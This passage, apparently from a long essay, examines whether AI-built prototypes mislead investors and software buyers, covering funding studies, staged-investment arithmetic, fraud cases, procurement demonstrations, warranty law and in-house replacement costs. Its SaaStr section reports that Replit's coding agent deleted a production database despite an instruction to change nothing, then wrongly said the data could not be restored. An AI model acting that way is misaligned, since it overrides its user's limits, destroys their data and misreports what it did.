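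Deals with less diligence had more very good and very bad outcomes, but in most of Fu and Taylor's comparisons, their average returns were no lower. This suggests that the hasty investors were not simply fooled. However, the returns are based on the company's valuation at its next round, which other investors set. Those investors may have been fooled too, and a company that fails may never have a next round.

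### Whether investors are fooled now

Investors are making a mistake if they pay more for companies with AI-built prototypes than those companies' later results justify. To detect this, researchers would need to know what each investor saw, what they paid and how the company turned out. The available studies measure only some of these things.

Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to following new products from launch to funding. They analysed 59,642 launches on Product Hunt, a website where start-ups show new products to early users. Because they could not see who had used AI, they identified product categories in which many launches were still hosted on website-building platforms and assumed that AI use was higher there. After mid-2022, when AI coding assistants became widely available, launches rose by 42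 percent in these categories relative to the others, and the time from setting up a website to launching fell by 17 percent.

The chance that a launched company would raise venture capital did not measurably change. The additional companies may have been as good as the earlier ones, or they may have been worse and investors failed to notice. However, the effect was 1.4 percentage points more favourable for founders whose last job was in computing than for other founders, and 2.9 points less favourable for former managers than for non-managers. Investors may have been judging the founder rather than the product, or technical founders may have built better products. The data are consistent with both explanations.

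Impink and Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?*, compared high-tech software start-ups that used generative AI in product development with similar ones that did not. Those that used it raised 15 percent less money, especially in markets where many similar companies had adopted AI. However, start-ups targeting broad markets raised 30 percent more if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release. A version dated two days later, *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, limits the claim to open-source AI used in open product development, so the result may not apply to a founder who builds privately with a commercial app builder.

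Impink and Wright suggest that widespread use of AI makes companies less distinctive. That explanation would reflect well on investors' judgement, but a company might also raise less because it needs less. A team that would have asked for $2 million to hire engineers may now ask for $1.7 million, which is 15 percent less, even if no investor discounted its product. Matching similar companies also cannot rule out hidden differences between those that chose AI and those that did not.

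Funding may also arrive sooner. *Generative AI and Firm-level Productivity* (2024) reports that after the release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, the time to first funding fell by about 20 percent for software start-ups relative to comparable ones. The study treats this as a sign of productivity, but it could also mean that founders had something to show investors earlier.

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided venture firms by how much of the work in their usual markets generative AI could do, and compared 15,830 first funding rounds from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Firms in the more exposed half made first investments about 12 percent smaller, and made 7 or 8 percent more of them. The total amount invested did not change significantly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the change to lower labour costs, which make it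 cheaper to try out an idea. Smaller cheques could also reflect doubts about what a prototype proves, but the exposure of a firm's markets to AI is not evidence of what its partners thought of a demonstration.

In the same paper, existing start-ups raised more money if they were more exposed to AI, meaning that AI could help with more of their tasks. This seems to contradict Impink and Wright. The estimate implies that a start-up with 10 percentage points more exposure, a typical difference in the sample, raised about 4 percent more. The estimated increase is about 50 percent between a company in which AI could help with no tasks and one in which it could help with all of them, but real start-ups differ much less. Both results could be correct, because a company that could use AI for a task doesn't necessarily do so.

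Investors have more companies to choose from. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found in *Prompted to Start* that after ChatGPT's release, 20 percent more start-ups formed in industries highly exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones.

Some investors say they have changed how they judge prototypes. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur and teacher who helped create the "lean startup" method, wrote in March 2026 that a minimal product, the smallest version worth testing on customers, "is no longer proof of your team's competency". In *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival*, he argues that knowing what to test and reaching customers are now harder. Blank gives no data on how other investors behave, but he notes that AI companies received two thirds of all venture capital in 2025. If Fu and Taylor's pattern still holds, investors may be checking least in the part of the market where competition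 is strongest.

### A small cheque buys time to find out

An investor can know that a prototype is fragile and still be right to fund it. A seed investment gives the investor an option, which is the right to invest more later without being obliged to. The company uses the first money to find out whether the app can become a product, and the investor pays for the rest only if the results are encouraging. Zhu and Motohashi mention that venture firms often release money in stages for this reason, and can stop if a company misses agreed milestones.

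In this invented example, the booking app has a 15 percent chance of becoming a successful product. Building it will cost $4 million, and the investor's stake will be worth $20 million if the app succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| How the investor pays | Calculation, in $ millions | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| All $4 million at once | 0.15 × 20 − 4 | −$1 million |
| $0.5 million first, and $3.5 million only if the app proves itself | 0.15 × (20 − 3.5) − 0.5 | +$1.975 million |
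| The same stages, but at four times the price | 0.15 × (5 − 3.5) − 0.5 | −$0.275 million |

Paying in stages turns a bad investment into a good one, even though the investor expects to lose the first $500,000 in 85 percent of cases. The failed prototypes that critics count may therefore be an expected cost of a sensible strategy.

In the third row, the company is priced as if its product were finished. The investor pays the same amounts for a stake a quarter as large, so success brings in only $5 million and the option is no longer worth buying. An investor who thinks a polished demonstration means a 50 percent chance of success will still accept this price, because the expected gain at those odds is $250,000.

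The strategy also fails if the investor learns nothing between the two payments. If the founder spends the first $500,000 on a better-looking demonstration, the investor's estimate of the chance of success stays at 15 percent. The second payment would cost $3.5 million for an expected return of $3 million, so the best choice is to stop and lose the first payment. The seed money has to produce evidence that a demonstration cannot, such as six months of bookings from paying salons.

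Later investors may also treat the first cheque as proof that someone checked the start-up. Fu and Taylor quote an account of the 2021 boom in which venture firms assumed that somebody else had already done the diligence, especially on start-ups with a lot of publicity. If the seed investor did little checking because $500,000 was too small a sum to justify more, a later investor is wrong to treat that investment as evidence of diligence.

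Light checking of small investments can be reasonable. Using what they call a simple calculation, Fu and Taylor estimate that doubling the hours of diligence adds value worth about 6 percent of the amount invested. For a $500,000 investment, that is $30,000. If doubling means another 118 hours, the extra work earns about $250 an hour, which may be less than a partner's time is worth. For a $5 million investment, it earns about $2,500 an hour. Checks that take an hour or two, such as trying to open one salon's records from another salon's account, could still be worthwhile for the $500,000 investment.

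Gupta and colleagues cite research on a precedent for this kind of investing. Amazon's rented computing services made it cheaper to start an internet company, and venture firms responded by backing more start-ups, a strategy nicknamed "spray and pray". Long-term performance weakened. Gupta and colleagues expect a better result this time because AI keeps reducing costs as a company grows. Their data run only to 2025, which is too early to know how the recent investments will turn out.

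### Early revenue

Paying customers are harder to produce than a demonstration, so an investor might ask to see revenue instead. In *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product*, Brodzinski (2026) followed up on three companies that had appeared in publicity for the app builder Lovable. Their early revenue figures are annual recurring revenue, which is supposed to be what subscribers pay in a year. A company only a few months old has to extrapolate this figure, often by multiplying its latest month's revenue by 12.

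| Company | Early annualised revenue | What Brodzinski found by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lumoo | €700,000 after nine months | No word on its target of €1 million by the end of 2025 |
| Plinq | $450,000 after three months | Total revenue of about $100,000 in six months |
| Quicktables | €90,000 after two months | Sold with little publicity |

Plinq's numbers are the most informative. Brodzinski exaggerates the gap by comparing six months' revenue with a full-year figure, but $100,000 in six months is still only $200,000 a year. The early figure implies revenue of $37,500 a month, so months four to six alone would have brought in $112,500 at that rate, more than the reported total for all six. If both reports cover the company's first six months, either its revenue fell or, as Brodzinski suspects, the early figure was too high.

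His evidence on the other two is weaker. A company can meet a target without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that the company missed it. Nor does a quiet sale establish that Quicktables had failed.

Lumoo and Plinq raised more than $600,000 and $250,000 respectively. Anton Osika, Lovable's chief executive, invested in both. He benefits when companies built with Lovable appear successful, so his investments are not independent evidence that they are. Brodzinski concedes that raising a few hundred thousand dollars in the first year is a strong start, but he does not consider a business successful until it can sustain itself.

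Three companies chosen for publicity are weak evidence about the typical customer of an app builder. Lovable would presumably promote its best examples, which supports Brodzinski's argument that big successes are rare. But some successes may be hard to find. Cao and Bhatia point out that founders often move their code off such platforms as their companies grow, and outsiders may then not be able to tell how the first version was built.

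An investor learns more from how long customers stay than from one good month. If 40 salons each pay $50 in the booking app's first month, the founder can report annualised revenue of $24,000. But if a quarter of the remaining salons leave every month and no new ones join, only seven will be left after six months, and the app will take in about $7,700 over the year.

Founders can also lie about revenue. In *Kalder CEO Pleads Guilty To Securities Fraud*, federal prosecutors in New York said the founder of the start-up Kalder had deceived more than a dozen venture investors about matters including its revenue and the brands it worked with. She pleaded guilty to securities fraud and agreed to forfeit nearly $7 million.

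### Mistakes and fraud

A founder has not necessarily done anything wrong if an investor overestimates them after an honest demonstration. US securities law forbids people who sell shares, including shares in private start-ups, from deceiving investors. They may not make an untrue statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, or leave out a material fact if the omission makes their other statements misleading. The main fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies only if the seller intended to deceive or was reckless, but parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act also cover negligence.

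A founder can choose which features of a booking app to show investors. But it could be fraud to tell them that the app confirms appointments automatically when a colleague is secretly typing the confirmations.

Prosecutors allege something similar on a larger scale at Nate, a shopping app founded in 2018 that promised to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025) that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, had told investors the app did this with AI, except in a few unusual cases. According to the indictment, the real automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

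According to the indictment, Saniger repeated the claim during investors' due diligence. He allegedly called the automation rate a trade secret and restricted access to the internal page that showed it. He raised more than $40 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel civil case, and *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) says he made the statements in both the seed and Series A rounds.

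The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes in *The First Real Test* that Saniger allegedly gave investors' orders priority so that they would go smoothly. An investor could have picked any pair of shoes, bought them through the app and seen exactly what Nate had promised. An unscripted test would not have exposed the contractors, but the automation records or the call centre bill might have. Whether purchases are automated also matters to the price, since each one completed by a person costs money.

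These are allegations. Saniger had pleaded not guilty, and no verdict had been reported as of Quinn Emanuel's account in mid-2026. Pretrial motions were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. The firm describes the case as the first about AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement. Nate's app predates coding agents, so the case is evidence about concealment, not about AI-generated prototypes.

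In 2021, the truck maker Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle SEC allegations, including one about a video in which a prototype seemed to drive along a road but was rolling downhill. Nikola neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

Builder.ai is a less certain example. The London company, which had raised more than $400 million to make app development largely automatic, collapsed in May 2025. A story then spread online that its AI had been 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, disputed this after interviewing former employees. He reported that the company had used many human developers to build customers' apps but also had engineers working on genuine AI tools. The Wall Street Journal had made a more modest accusation in 2019, reporting that the company, then named Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of the work its AI did.

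Builder.ai's immediate financial trouble was easier to establish. The company had sharply reduced its earlier sales figures, and a lender had seized most of its cash. An investor who checked only whether people were secretly doing the work credited to AI could have missed the problem with the sales figures.

### The copy of Monday.com

Demonstrations may also affect the price of companies that did not make them. In early February 2026, CNBC reported that two of its journalists, neither of them a programmer, had used Anthropic's coding agent to build a working imitation of the project management service Monday.com in under an hour. Some later accounts linked the experiment to that month's fall in software shares.

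Software shares had already dropped sharply earlier that week, after Anthropic released tools for legal and other office work. CNBC built the copy to test the fears behind that sell-off, so the timing does not suggest that the copy started it. Monday.com's own shares fell steeply a few days later, on the day it gave a weaker revenue forecast than analysts had expected. The copy may have added to investors' worries, but separating its effect from that of the other news would require evidence such as trading data from the minutes after CNBC published it.

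The experiment showed that the visible features of a project-management service had become cheap to imitate. It did not test whether a company with 500 employees would move its projects to the copy or, if it did, who would repair the software. Shareholders could still have had a good reason to sell, because a cheap imitation can force the original vendor to lower its prices even if few customers leave.

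## How demonstrations enter purchasing decisions

A good-looking demonstration can mislead a company into buying a vendor's software. It can also mislead a company into cancelling a vendor's contract and switching to a version that its own staff have generated, as CNBC's copy of Monday.com might tempt some to do. An investor can be wrong about most start-ups and still make money, but a company usually buys only one booking system, and its staff have to use it every day.

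### From the sales meeting to daily use

Suppose a chain of 40 salons is thinking of buying the booking app. Its operations director and finance director watch the founder book a Tuesday appointment and like what they see. If the chain buys the app, receptionists will take bookings on it while customers wait, a technician will connect it to the tills, and a bookkeeper will match payments to appointments. These people know which situations cause trouble, but the directors, who won't work with the app themselves, may choose it before asking any of them.

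In *A Vibe Coded SaaS Killed My Team* (2025), Cendyne, a pseudonymous engineer, describes how company leaders decided to save money by replacing their own system with another firm's SaaS (software as a service) platform, which customers rent and use online. The leaders told staff about layoffs before signing a contract. Cendyne, who had to move the data, tested the platform for two hours and placed orders without paying or giving any contact details. Cendyne also expected the platform to break US laws on privacy, marketing messages and accessibility, since its maker had no American customers. Cendyne inferred from the platform's appearance that AI had written it. That may be wrong, but being able to order without paying would matter to a buyer whether or not AI wrote the software.

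In a pilot, part of a company uses the software for real work for a limited time. This lets the people who would use the software try it, but a pilot can still miss rare faults. Suppose the app loses one booking in 5,000, and two salons try it for six weeks, each taking 40 bookings a day, six days a week. They will take 2,880 bookings, with a 56 percent chance that none is lost. After the roll-out, 40 salons will take 1,600 bookings a day and lose about one every three days. The founder may also have answered every call personally during the pilot, which is much harder with 40 salons.

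The contract is the buyer's best chance to oblige the vendor to deliver what it demonstrated. The chain can list the tasks the app must perform, set a deadline for fixing serious faults, and secure the right to move its data elsewhere if the vendor closes. It can also start with ten salons and commit to the other 30 only if the app works well there, much as an investor pays in stages.

### What the 95 percent figure measures

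People often cite failed pilots as evidence that AI prototypes do not become products. CMS Critic, a trade site, argues that vibe coding ignores an "adoption gap" and cites research from MIT's NANDA project reporting that 95 percent of generative AI pilots fail to deliver a measurable return.

The number comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report on companies adopting AI tools for their staff. It does not track ordinary software written by AI. The report counted a tool as successful only if people at the company credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A pilot could therefore fail because staff ignored a reliable tool, or because nobody measured the result. A fragile booking app could still count as a success if it saved receptionists' time for six months and then lost its database.

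The 95 percent figure also includes organisations that never ran a pilot. The report found that 60 percent of organisations had evaluated a tool built for a specific task, 20 percent had reached a pilot and 5 percent had put one into use. By those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. Measuring the prototype-to-product gap would instead require following a sample of generated prototypes and counting how many became software that outsiders could rely on, and at what cost.

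### Government buyers

Some US government agencies adopted demonstrations because they wanted better evidence than a written proposal. In a purchase called FLASH, the Department of Homeland Security had companies carry out a real programming task on video, as Nextgov's *The next big thing in IT procurement* (2017) describes. The department cancelled the purchase in 2017 after losing bidders protested, but the method spread. The Department of Veterans Affairs calls its version "Show Me, Don't Tell Me". In some of its purchases, bidders submit a working prototype through a private code repository, often in place of the technical sections of a written proposal.

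The better versions of this method already guard against demonstrations that show the software only under ideal conditions. FCW (2019), a magazine about government technology, described a purchase in which the agency warned bidders that it might "trigger arbitrary failures to see how the solution responds". The agency also required bidders to hand over their source code, and it gave more weight to the quality of their previous work than to the demonstration. The Federal Acquisition Institute's *Technical Demonstrations* recommends the method partly because the people who will use the software can take part. The State of Arkansas' *Facilitating Demonstrations in Evaluation* (2023) tells staff to save a copy of each bidder's technical scores before the demonstration. Anyone reviewing the purchase can then see how much the demonstration changed the scores.

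Steve Kelman, a former head of federal procurement policy, considered in FCW (2019) whether bidders would learn to fake demonstrations. He thought this was harder than faking a proposal because "it is what is produced that counts". That was reasonable when a bidder needed capable engineers to produce anything, but coding agents now weaken the argument, at least for the small projects to which Kelman thought demonstrations were best suited. He also suggested that the people who take part in the demonstration should be assigned to the project if their company wins, and this idea has held up better.

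AI has made written proposals easier to produce. The Department of Commerce (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies received 40 percent more proposals, driven by AI tools, and nearly 90 percent of those proposals did not comply with the requirements. The department suggests that agencies require vendors to disclose how far they used AI in written submissions, so that evaluators can judge the expertise behind them. Guidance on AI-generated prototypes is much harder to find, although they raise the same doubt about a vendor's expertise. An agency that responds to the increase in proposals by asking for more demonstrations may therefore face the same problem when it evaluates those.

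Disclosure also helps only if an agency has someone who can interpret it. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that vendors had sometimes brought AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. The agencies reported difficulties with access to experts, early testing and continuous evaluation. Those findings concern purchases of AI systems, but an agency without experts would also have trouble inspecting a prototype's code.

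### When a demonstration becomes a promise

If the delivered software does less than the demonstration showed, an American buyer may have a claim for breach of an express warranty, a promise about what the seller is selling. The rules are in Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under section 2-313, a seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, by describing them, or by showing a sample or model. The statement, promise, description, sample or model must become "part of the basis of the bargain", which roughly means part of what the buyer agreed to pay for.

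A seller can give a warranty without using the word or intending to give one, but praise and opinion are not warranties. When the founder of the booking app tells the salon chain that "the app blocks double bookings", that is a statement of fact, while "your clients will love it" is praise. The demonstration may also count as a model, and the delivered app then has to do what the directors saw. Even then, a warranty based on one Tuesday booking would not cover 40 salons using the app at once.

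The written contract often removes much of this protection. Section 2-316 makes it hard for a seller to give an express warranty and then disclaim it in the same contract. But many contracts include a merger clause stating that the document is the whole agreement. Under section 2-202, a court will then usually refuse to consider earlier spoken promises, including those made in a sales meeting, unless the buyer can show something like fraud. Vendors also commonly limit damages to the fees the customer has paid.

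Trying the software can even weaken a buyer's position. The code automatically adds some implied warranties to a sale, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A buyer who has examined the goods or a model as fully as it wanted loses that protection for any defect the examination should have revealed. The salon chain would do better to attach to the contract a list of what it saw and what it still needs.

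Courts in many states have not settled whether Article 2 covers online software. Article 2 applies to goods, which are movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, comparing a program on a disk to music on a compact disc. A customer of an online service gets access to a program on someone else's server but no copy of it, so some courts treat the deal as a service. Others apply the rules for goods directly or by analogy. If Article 2 does not apply, the buyer has to rely on the contract and the general law of misrepresentation, which makes the attached list more important.

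### New EU rules

The European Union has adopted two laws that cover more software, though neither entitles a disappointed buyer to a refund. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by that date. It treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The maker is liable for certain harm caused by a defect even if it was not negligent, and cannot exclude that liability by contract.

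Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. If a faulty update to the booking app erased clients' allergy records, a client who then had a severe reaction to hair dye might have a claim against the app's maker. The salon could not use the directive to recover its lost income, and a data leak alone does not trigger liability. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the salon chain could not avoid the directive by building the app itself.

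The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, including secure design and security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The act generally does not cover an online service that people reach only through a website. If the service also has a phone app that cannot work without it, the act usually covers both the app and the maker's servers.

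The act also allows a company to demonstrate a prototype that does not meet the requirements, but a visible sign must state this and explain that the product will not go on sale until it does. Few sales demonstrations have included such a sign.

### The cost of keeping an in-house version

The second decision looks easy when an employee has generated a working copy of a vendor's software over a weekend. In this invented example, a company pays a vendor $60,000 a year, or $180,000 over three years. Its own version would cost $10,000 to build. Keeping it running would take a quarter of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, plus $15,000 a year for hosting and security. If *s* is the share of the engineer's time, the cost over three years is:

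in-house cost = $10,000 + 3 × ($200,000 × *s* + $15,000)

With *s* at 25 percent, this comes to $205,000, so the company should keep the vendor. The result is sensitive to the amount of upkeep.

| Upkeep, as a share of one engineer | In-house cost over three years | Compared with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $85,000 | $95,000 cheaper |
| 12.5% | $130,000 | $50,000 cheaper |
| 25% | $205,000 | $25,000 dearer |
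| 50% | $355,000 | $175,000 dearer |

The two options break even when upkeep takes about 21 percent of the engineer's time. In a 2,000-hour working year, that is about eight hours a week, less than two hours below the original estimate of 25 percent. Nobody could estimate upkeep that precisely from a demonstration. The cost of the first version hardly matters by comparison, because even if the agent built it for free, the break-even point would rise only to 22.5 percent.

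Better agents could change the answer by doing part of the upkeep. If they halved upkeep costs to 12.5 percent and cost another $5,000 a year to run, the in-house version would cost $145,000 and save the company $35,000. There is still little evidence on whether agents can do this over years, as the benchmarks of repeated changes showed.

Other costs can favor either option. Purchased software needs attention too, and if the vendor's product also took a tenth of the engineer's time, it would cost $240,000 and the in-house version would be cheaper at the original 25 percent. But the company is responsible for whatever goes wrong with software it builds. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will AI Eat SaaS' Lunch* argues that companies buy software largely to transfer risk, and that after a leak from an in-house system there is "no vendor to sue". The usual limits on damages reduce how much risk the buyer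 transfers, but a vendor still supplies security certificates and fixes.

Building in-house may not free the company from vendors, because someone has to host the app. PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026) reported on 7 December that the vibe-coding start-ups Mocha, Anything and Rocket are closing, so their customers have to move their applications elsewhere.

Companies sometimes come to rely on a prototype without deciding to. Craycraft (2026), in *When to vibe code an app and when to hire someone*, recommends building a first version with AI but considers a good prototype more dangerous than a bad one, because colleagues start to depend on it and throwing it away feels wasteful. His firm, thoughtbot, sells software development, so it benefits when companies take this advice, though the warning is consistent with the arithmetic.

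### Companies that switched, and one that switched back

Several firms have replaced purchased software and say they are better off. In *Production > Prototype* (2026), Warner, a software director at NRC Health, describes replacing an outside company's survey platform that supported 30 to 40 percent of NRC Health's revenue. The platform was 18 years old and nobody at the company owned it. Two engineers had an AI-assisted replacement in production within 90 days, and Warner puts the vendor savings at $500,000. This was clearly more than a demonstration, but Warner led the project, and its first 90 days cannot show what upkeep will cost.

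Many of the other examples concern Salesforce, the largest seller of customer relationship management (CRM) software, which tracks a company's contacts and sales. Greenleaf Management, an Atlanta property manager with about 55 employees, replaced its Salesforce software with an app built using Replit and Claude Code. The Information's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* reports savings of about $100,000 a year and upkeep of about $300 a month. At the example's rate of $100 an hour, $300 covers three hours of an engineer's time, so the upkeep figure probably excludes work by Greenleaf's own staff.

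*美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*, 李's Chinese summary of that article, adds that Greenleaf had employed one person full time and paid a consultant just to look after its Salesforce account. Greenleaf had also dropped two property-software vendors. A comparison that counted only the Salesforce subscription would have left out most of the reasons to switch.

The cost of building the software can also be left out. According to the same summary, four engineers at the Seattle Seawolves, a rugby team, spent four months on an app that replaced Salesforce and a ticketing system and cut software spending by about $100,000. If the four worked on it full time and cost as much as the engineer in the example, the app cost about $267,000 to build. At $100,000 a year, the savings would take two years and eight months to cover that cost, not counting upkeep.

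Cancelling a larger contract frees more money to maintain the replacement. Martin reports in *Why Vibe-Coded CRMs Are Not the End of Salesforce* that Fred Turner, head of the health insurer Curative, says he cancelled a $600,000 Salesforce contract after building a replacement in two months. Turner called maintenance "definitely one of the most challenging pieces" but thought it was worth it. If $600,000 was the annual price and the example's other figures applied, Curative could employ almost three engineers on maintenance before Salesforce became cheaper.

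At least one company has replaced commercial software with its own tool and then gone back. *What you can't vibe code* (Brikman, 2026) reproduces two posts about an unnamed start-up. In March 2026, its head of quality testing, who was not a developer, built a tool for tracking the team's tasks. The start-up dropped products such as Jira and Linear, and the first post called the new tool "faaar better than JIRA". By late July, the start-up was using Linear again because maintaining its own tool took time away from people's work. The posts come from the sister of an employee, so the details are second-hand.

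The start-up probably had less to gain than NRC Health, because good task trackers are cheap and the person maintaining the start-up's own had another job. Changebot's *The customer always comes back* describes a more sweeping case, in which a dozen customers of one software company left to use their own versions and all returned within two or three months. That account is a vendor's retelling of a friend's story, and both would like it to be typical.

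The number of companies switching depends on what counts as a replacement. Activant Capital cites a 2026 Retool survey of 817 practitioners in which 35 percent of teams had replaced at least one purchased tool. Retool sells software for building internal tools, so its respondents may be keener than most to build their own, and one replaced tool could be a simple form. The effect on the accounting software market was still small in July, according to *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet* (Gaetano, 2026).

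Large companies are moving more slowly. The drug maker Sanofi wants to shift 80 percent of the work now handled by ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors to agents and other tools, and save at least $10 million a year. But 李 reports considerable resistance inside the company. Martin points out that even Anthropic has advertised for Salesforce developers.

### SaaStr and Replit

SaaStr has made both decisions in public, and its first attempt went badly. In July 2025 its founder, Jason Lemkin, was using Replit's agent to build a database of business contacts. The agent deleted the live data even though he had told it not to change anything. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported the loss of records for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version,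 but he tried and recovered the data.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated this. A language model's account of its own mistake is not good evidence of the cause. The practical problem was that an agent meant for development work could reach the production database, and Lemkin's freeze was apparently just an instruction, with nothing to block a change.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change the code. These changes addressed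 the cause better than a firmer instruction to the agent would have.

In SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production*, Lemkin wrote that the agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The login system was so complicated that it broke and leaked data. The app's core features worked, but it had still not launched after more than 100 hours of work.

By then SaaStr had put three simpler apps into production in 30 days. One was a new home page, with the old site kept online as a backup. Another was a new interface for an AI adviser that founders were already using. The third estimated start-ups' value, using calculations that Lemkin had worked out and tested before he asked Replit's agent for an interface. A rounding error still distorted valuations of deals under $5 million by 37 percent, and SaaStr took three weeks to notice. Lemkin advises founders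 to triple their time estimates for everything after the demonstration.

SaaStr later reported in *We've Built 12 Vibe Coded Apps Used 800,000 Times* that Lemkin maintained more than 12 apps in a total of about an hour a day. That is about 18 percent of a 2,000-hour working year, just under the break-even point in the example. He says the hour excludes the time he spends thinking about the apps. A founder's hour may also be worth more than an engineer's.

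In 2026 SaaStr replaced a vendor's website that its conference sponsors used to manage their booths. It had paid more than $10,000 a year for the site, and the vendor kept postponing features it wanted. Someone who was not an engineer built the replacement in about a day and a half, including a map on which sponsors choose their booth. SaaStr's *The Rise of the N=1 App* says the company switched because of the missing features, not the price. At $100 an hour, the old fee would pay for only about two hours of upkeep a week, so the switch might not have made sense on cost alone. SaaStr had also been building production apps for nine months by then.

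SaaStr's figures are self-reported, and it has a commercial tie to Replit, which taught more than ten classes at SaaStr's conference in May 2026. SaaStr's choices may be more informative than its enthusiasm. It kept Salesforce instead of building its own CRM. Salesforce still holds every deal, contact and sponsorship, and SaaStr's agents read and update the records there.

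## Staged demonstrations before generative AI

Most companies that have replaced purchased software with AI-built versions did so recently, so it is too early to tell how their choices will turn out. The outcomes of older demonstrations are known, and some of those demonstrations badly misled the people who watched them.

### The Georgetown–IBM translations

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered sentences on punched cards, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The New York Times put the story on its front page. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the historian John Hutchins considers the demonstration probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever received.

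Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had attended the field's first conference in 1952 and decided that a working experiment would achieve more than more theory would. His colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, chose the sentences and devised the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. It had six grammar rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, which counted word stems and endings separately. IBM's press release mentioned more than 60 sentences. Most were about organic chemistry, and the rest covered subjects such as law, politics and military affairs.

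Each dictionary entry contained one or two English translations and up to three code numbers. Under five of the rules, the program looked for a particular code on a neighbouring entry, then chose a translation, changed the word order or did both. Under the sixth rule, it used the first translation and kept the original word order.

| Russian word | Possible translations | How the program chose |
|---|---|---|
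| *ugl-* | coal, angle | By the ending: *-ya* gave "coal" and *-a* gave "angle" |
| *stroyatsya* | are constructed, line up | By a code on the noun before it: roads "are constructed", troops "line up" |
| *yavlyayetsya* | appears, constitutes | By a code on the word before it: Vladimir "appears", penal law "constitutes" |

The choice between "coal" and "angle" used real evidence from Russian grammar. The last choice, between "constitutes" and "appears" as translations of the same verb, was much more contrived. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, Garvin put the code for "constitutes" on "compounds", although the subject of the verb is "science". Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". The entry for Vladimir had the code for "appears" because the only sentences about him were about his arriving late for work and earning a large salary. Russian can use the same verb in "Vladimir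 is the director", so if someone had added that sentence, the program would have begun its translation with "Vladimir appears".

Garvin also chose sentences that avoided many of the usual difficulties of translation. They included no questions, no negatives and no sentences that joined two clauses. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so a translator has to work out where English needs them, but these sentences needed very few.

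Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, asks whether this amounted to deception and concludes that the program did produce its translations from the dictionary and rules. With a larger dictionary, it could have translated more chemistry sentences if they followed the same patterns as the originals. But Garvin had written codes specifically for the sentences on general subjects, with no prospect of extending them. Journalists mostly quoted the general sentences because they were more interesting, so newspaper readers saw the least representative part of the demonstration.

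The presenters did disclose the small scale. All the newspapers reported the 250 words and six rules, and Dostert said it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, 80 times the vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules. IBM warned in its press release that even this small experiment needed two and a half times as many instructions as simulating a guided missile's flight, but very few reporters repeated the warning.

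The money came later and less directly than people often assume. Georgetown received about $400,000 over three years and then nearly $1.5 million, which the Central Intelligence Agency paid through the National Science Foundation. Hutchins calls the funding the immediate result of the demonstration in one paper, but in the other he says that Georgetown had no official support for further research until June 1956, when Soviet interest seemed to prompt the grant. The demonstration had helped create that interest. Dimitrij Panov, the director of a Soviet institute, visited IBM in early 1954, apparently saw the system and went on to lead a Soviet translation project.

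Georgetown's new team spent a few months examining the 1954 codes and then abandoned them. The demonstration had attracted funding for a large research project but contributed little to its method.

### The first-step fallacy

Dostert called the experiment the "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. The comparison fits only if the remaining work is mostly improving the same basic design. That was largely true for the Wrights, who flew about 24 miles in a single flight less than two years later.

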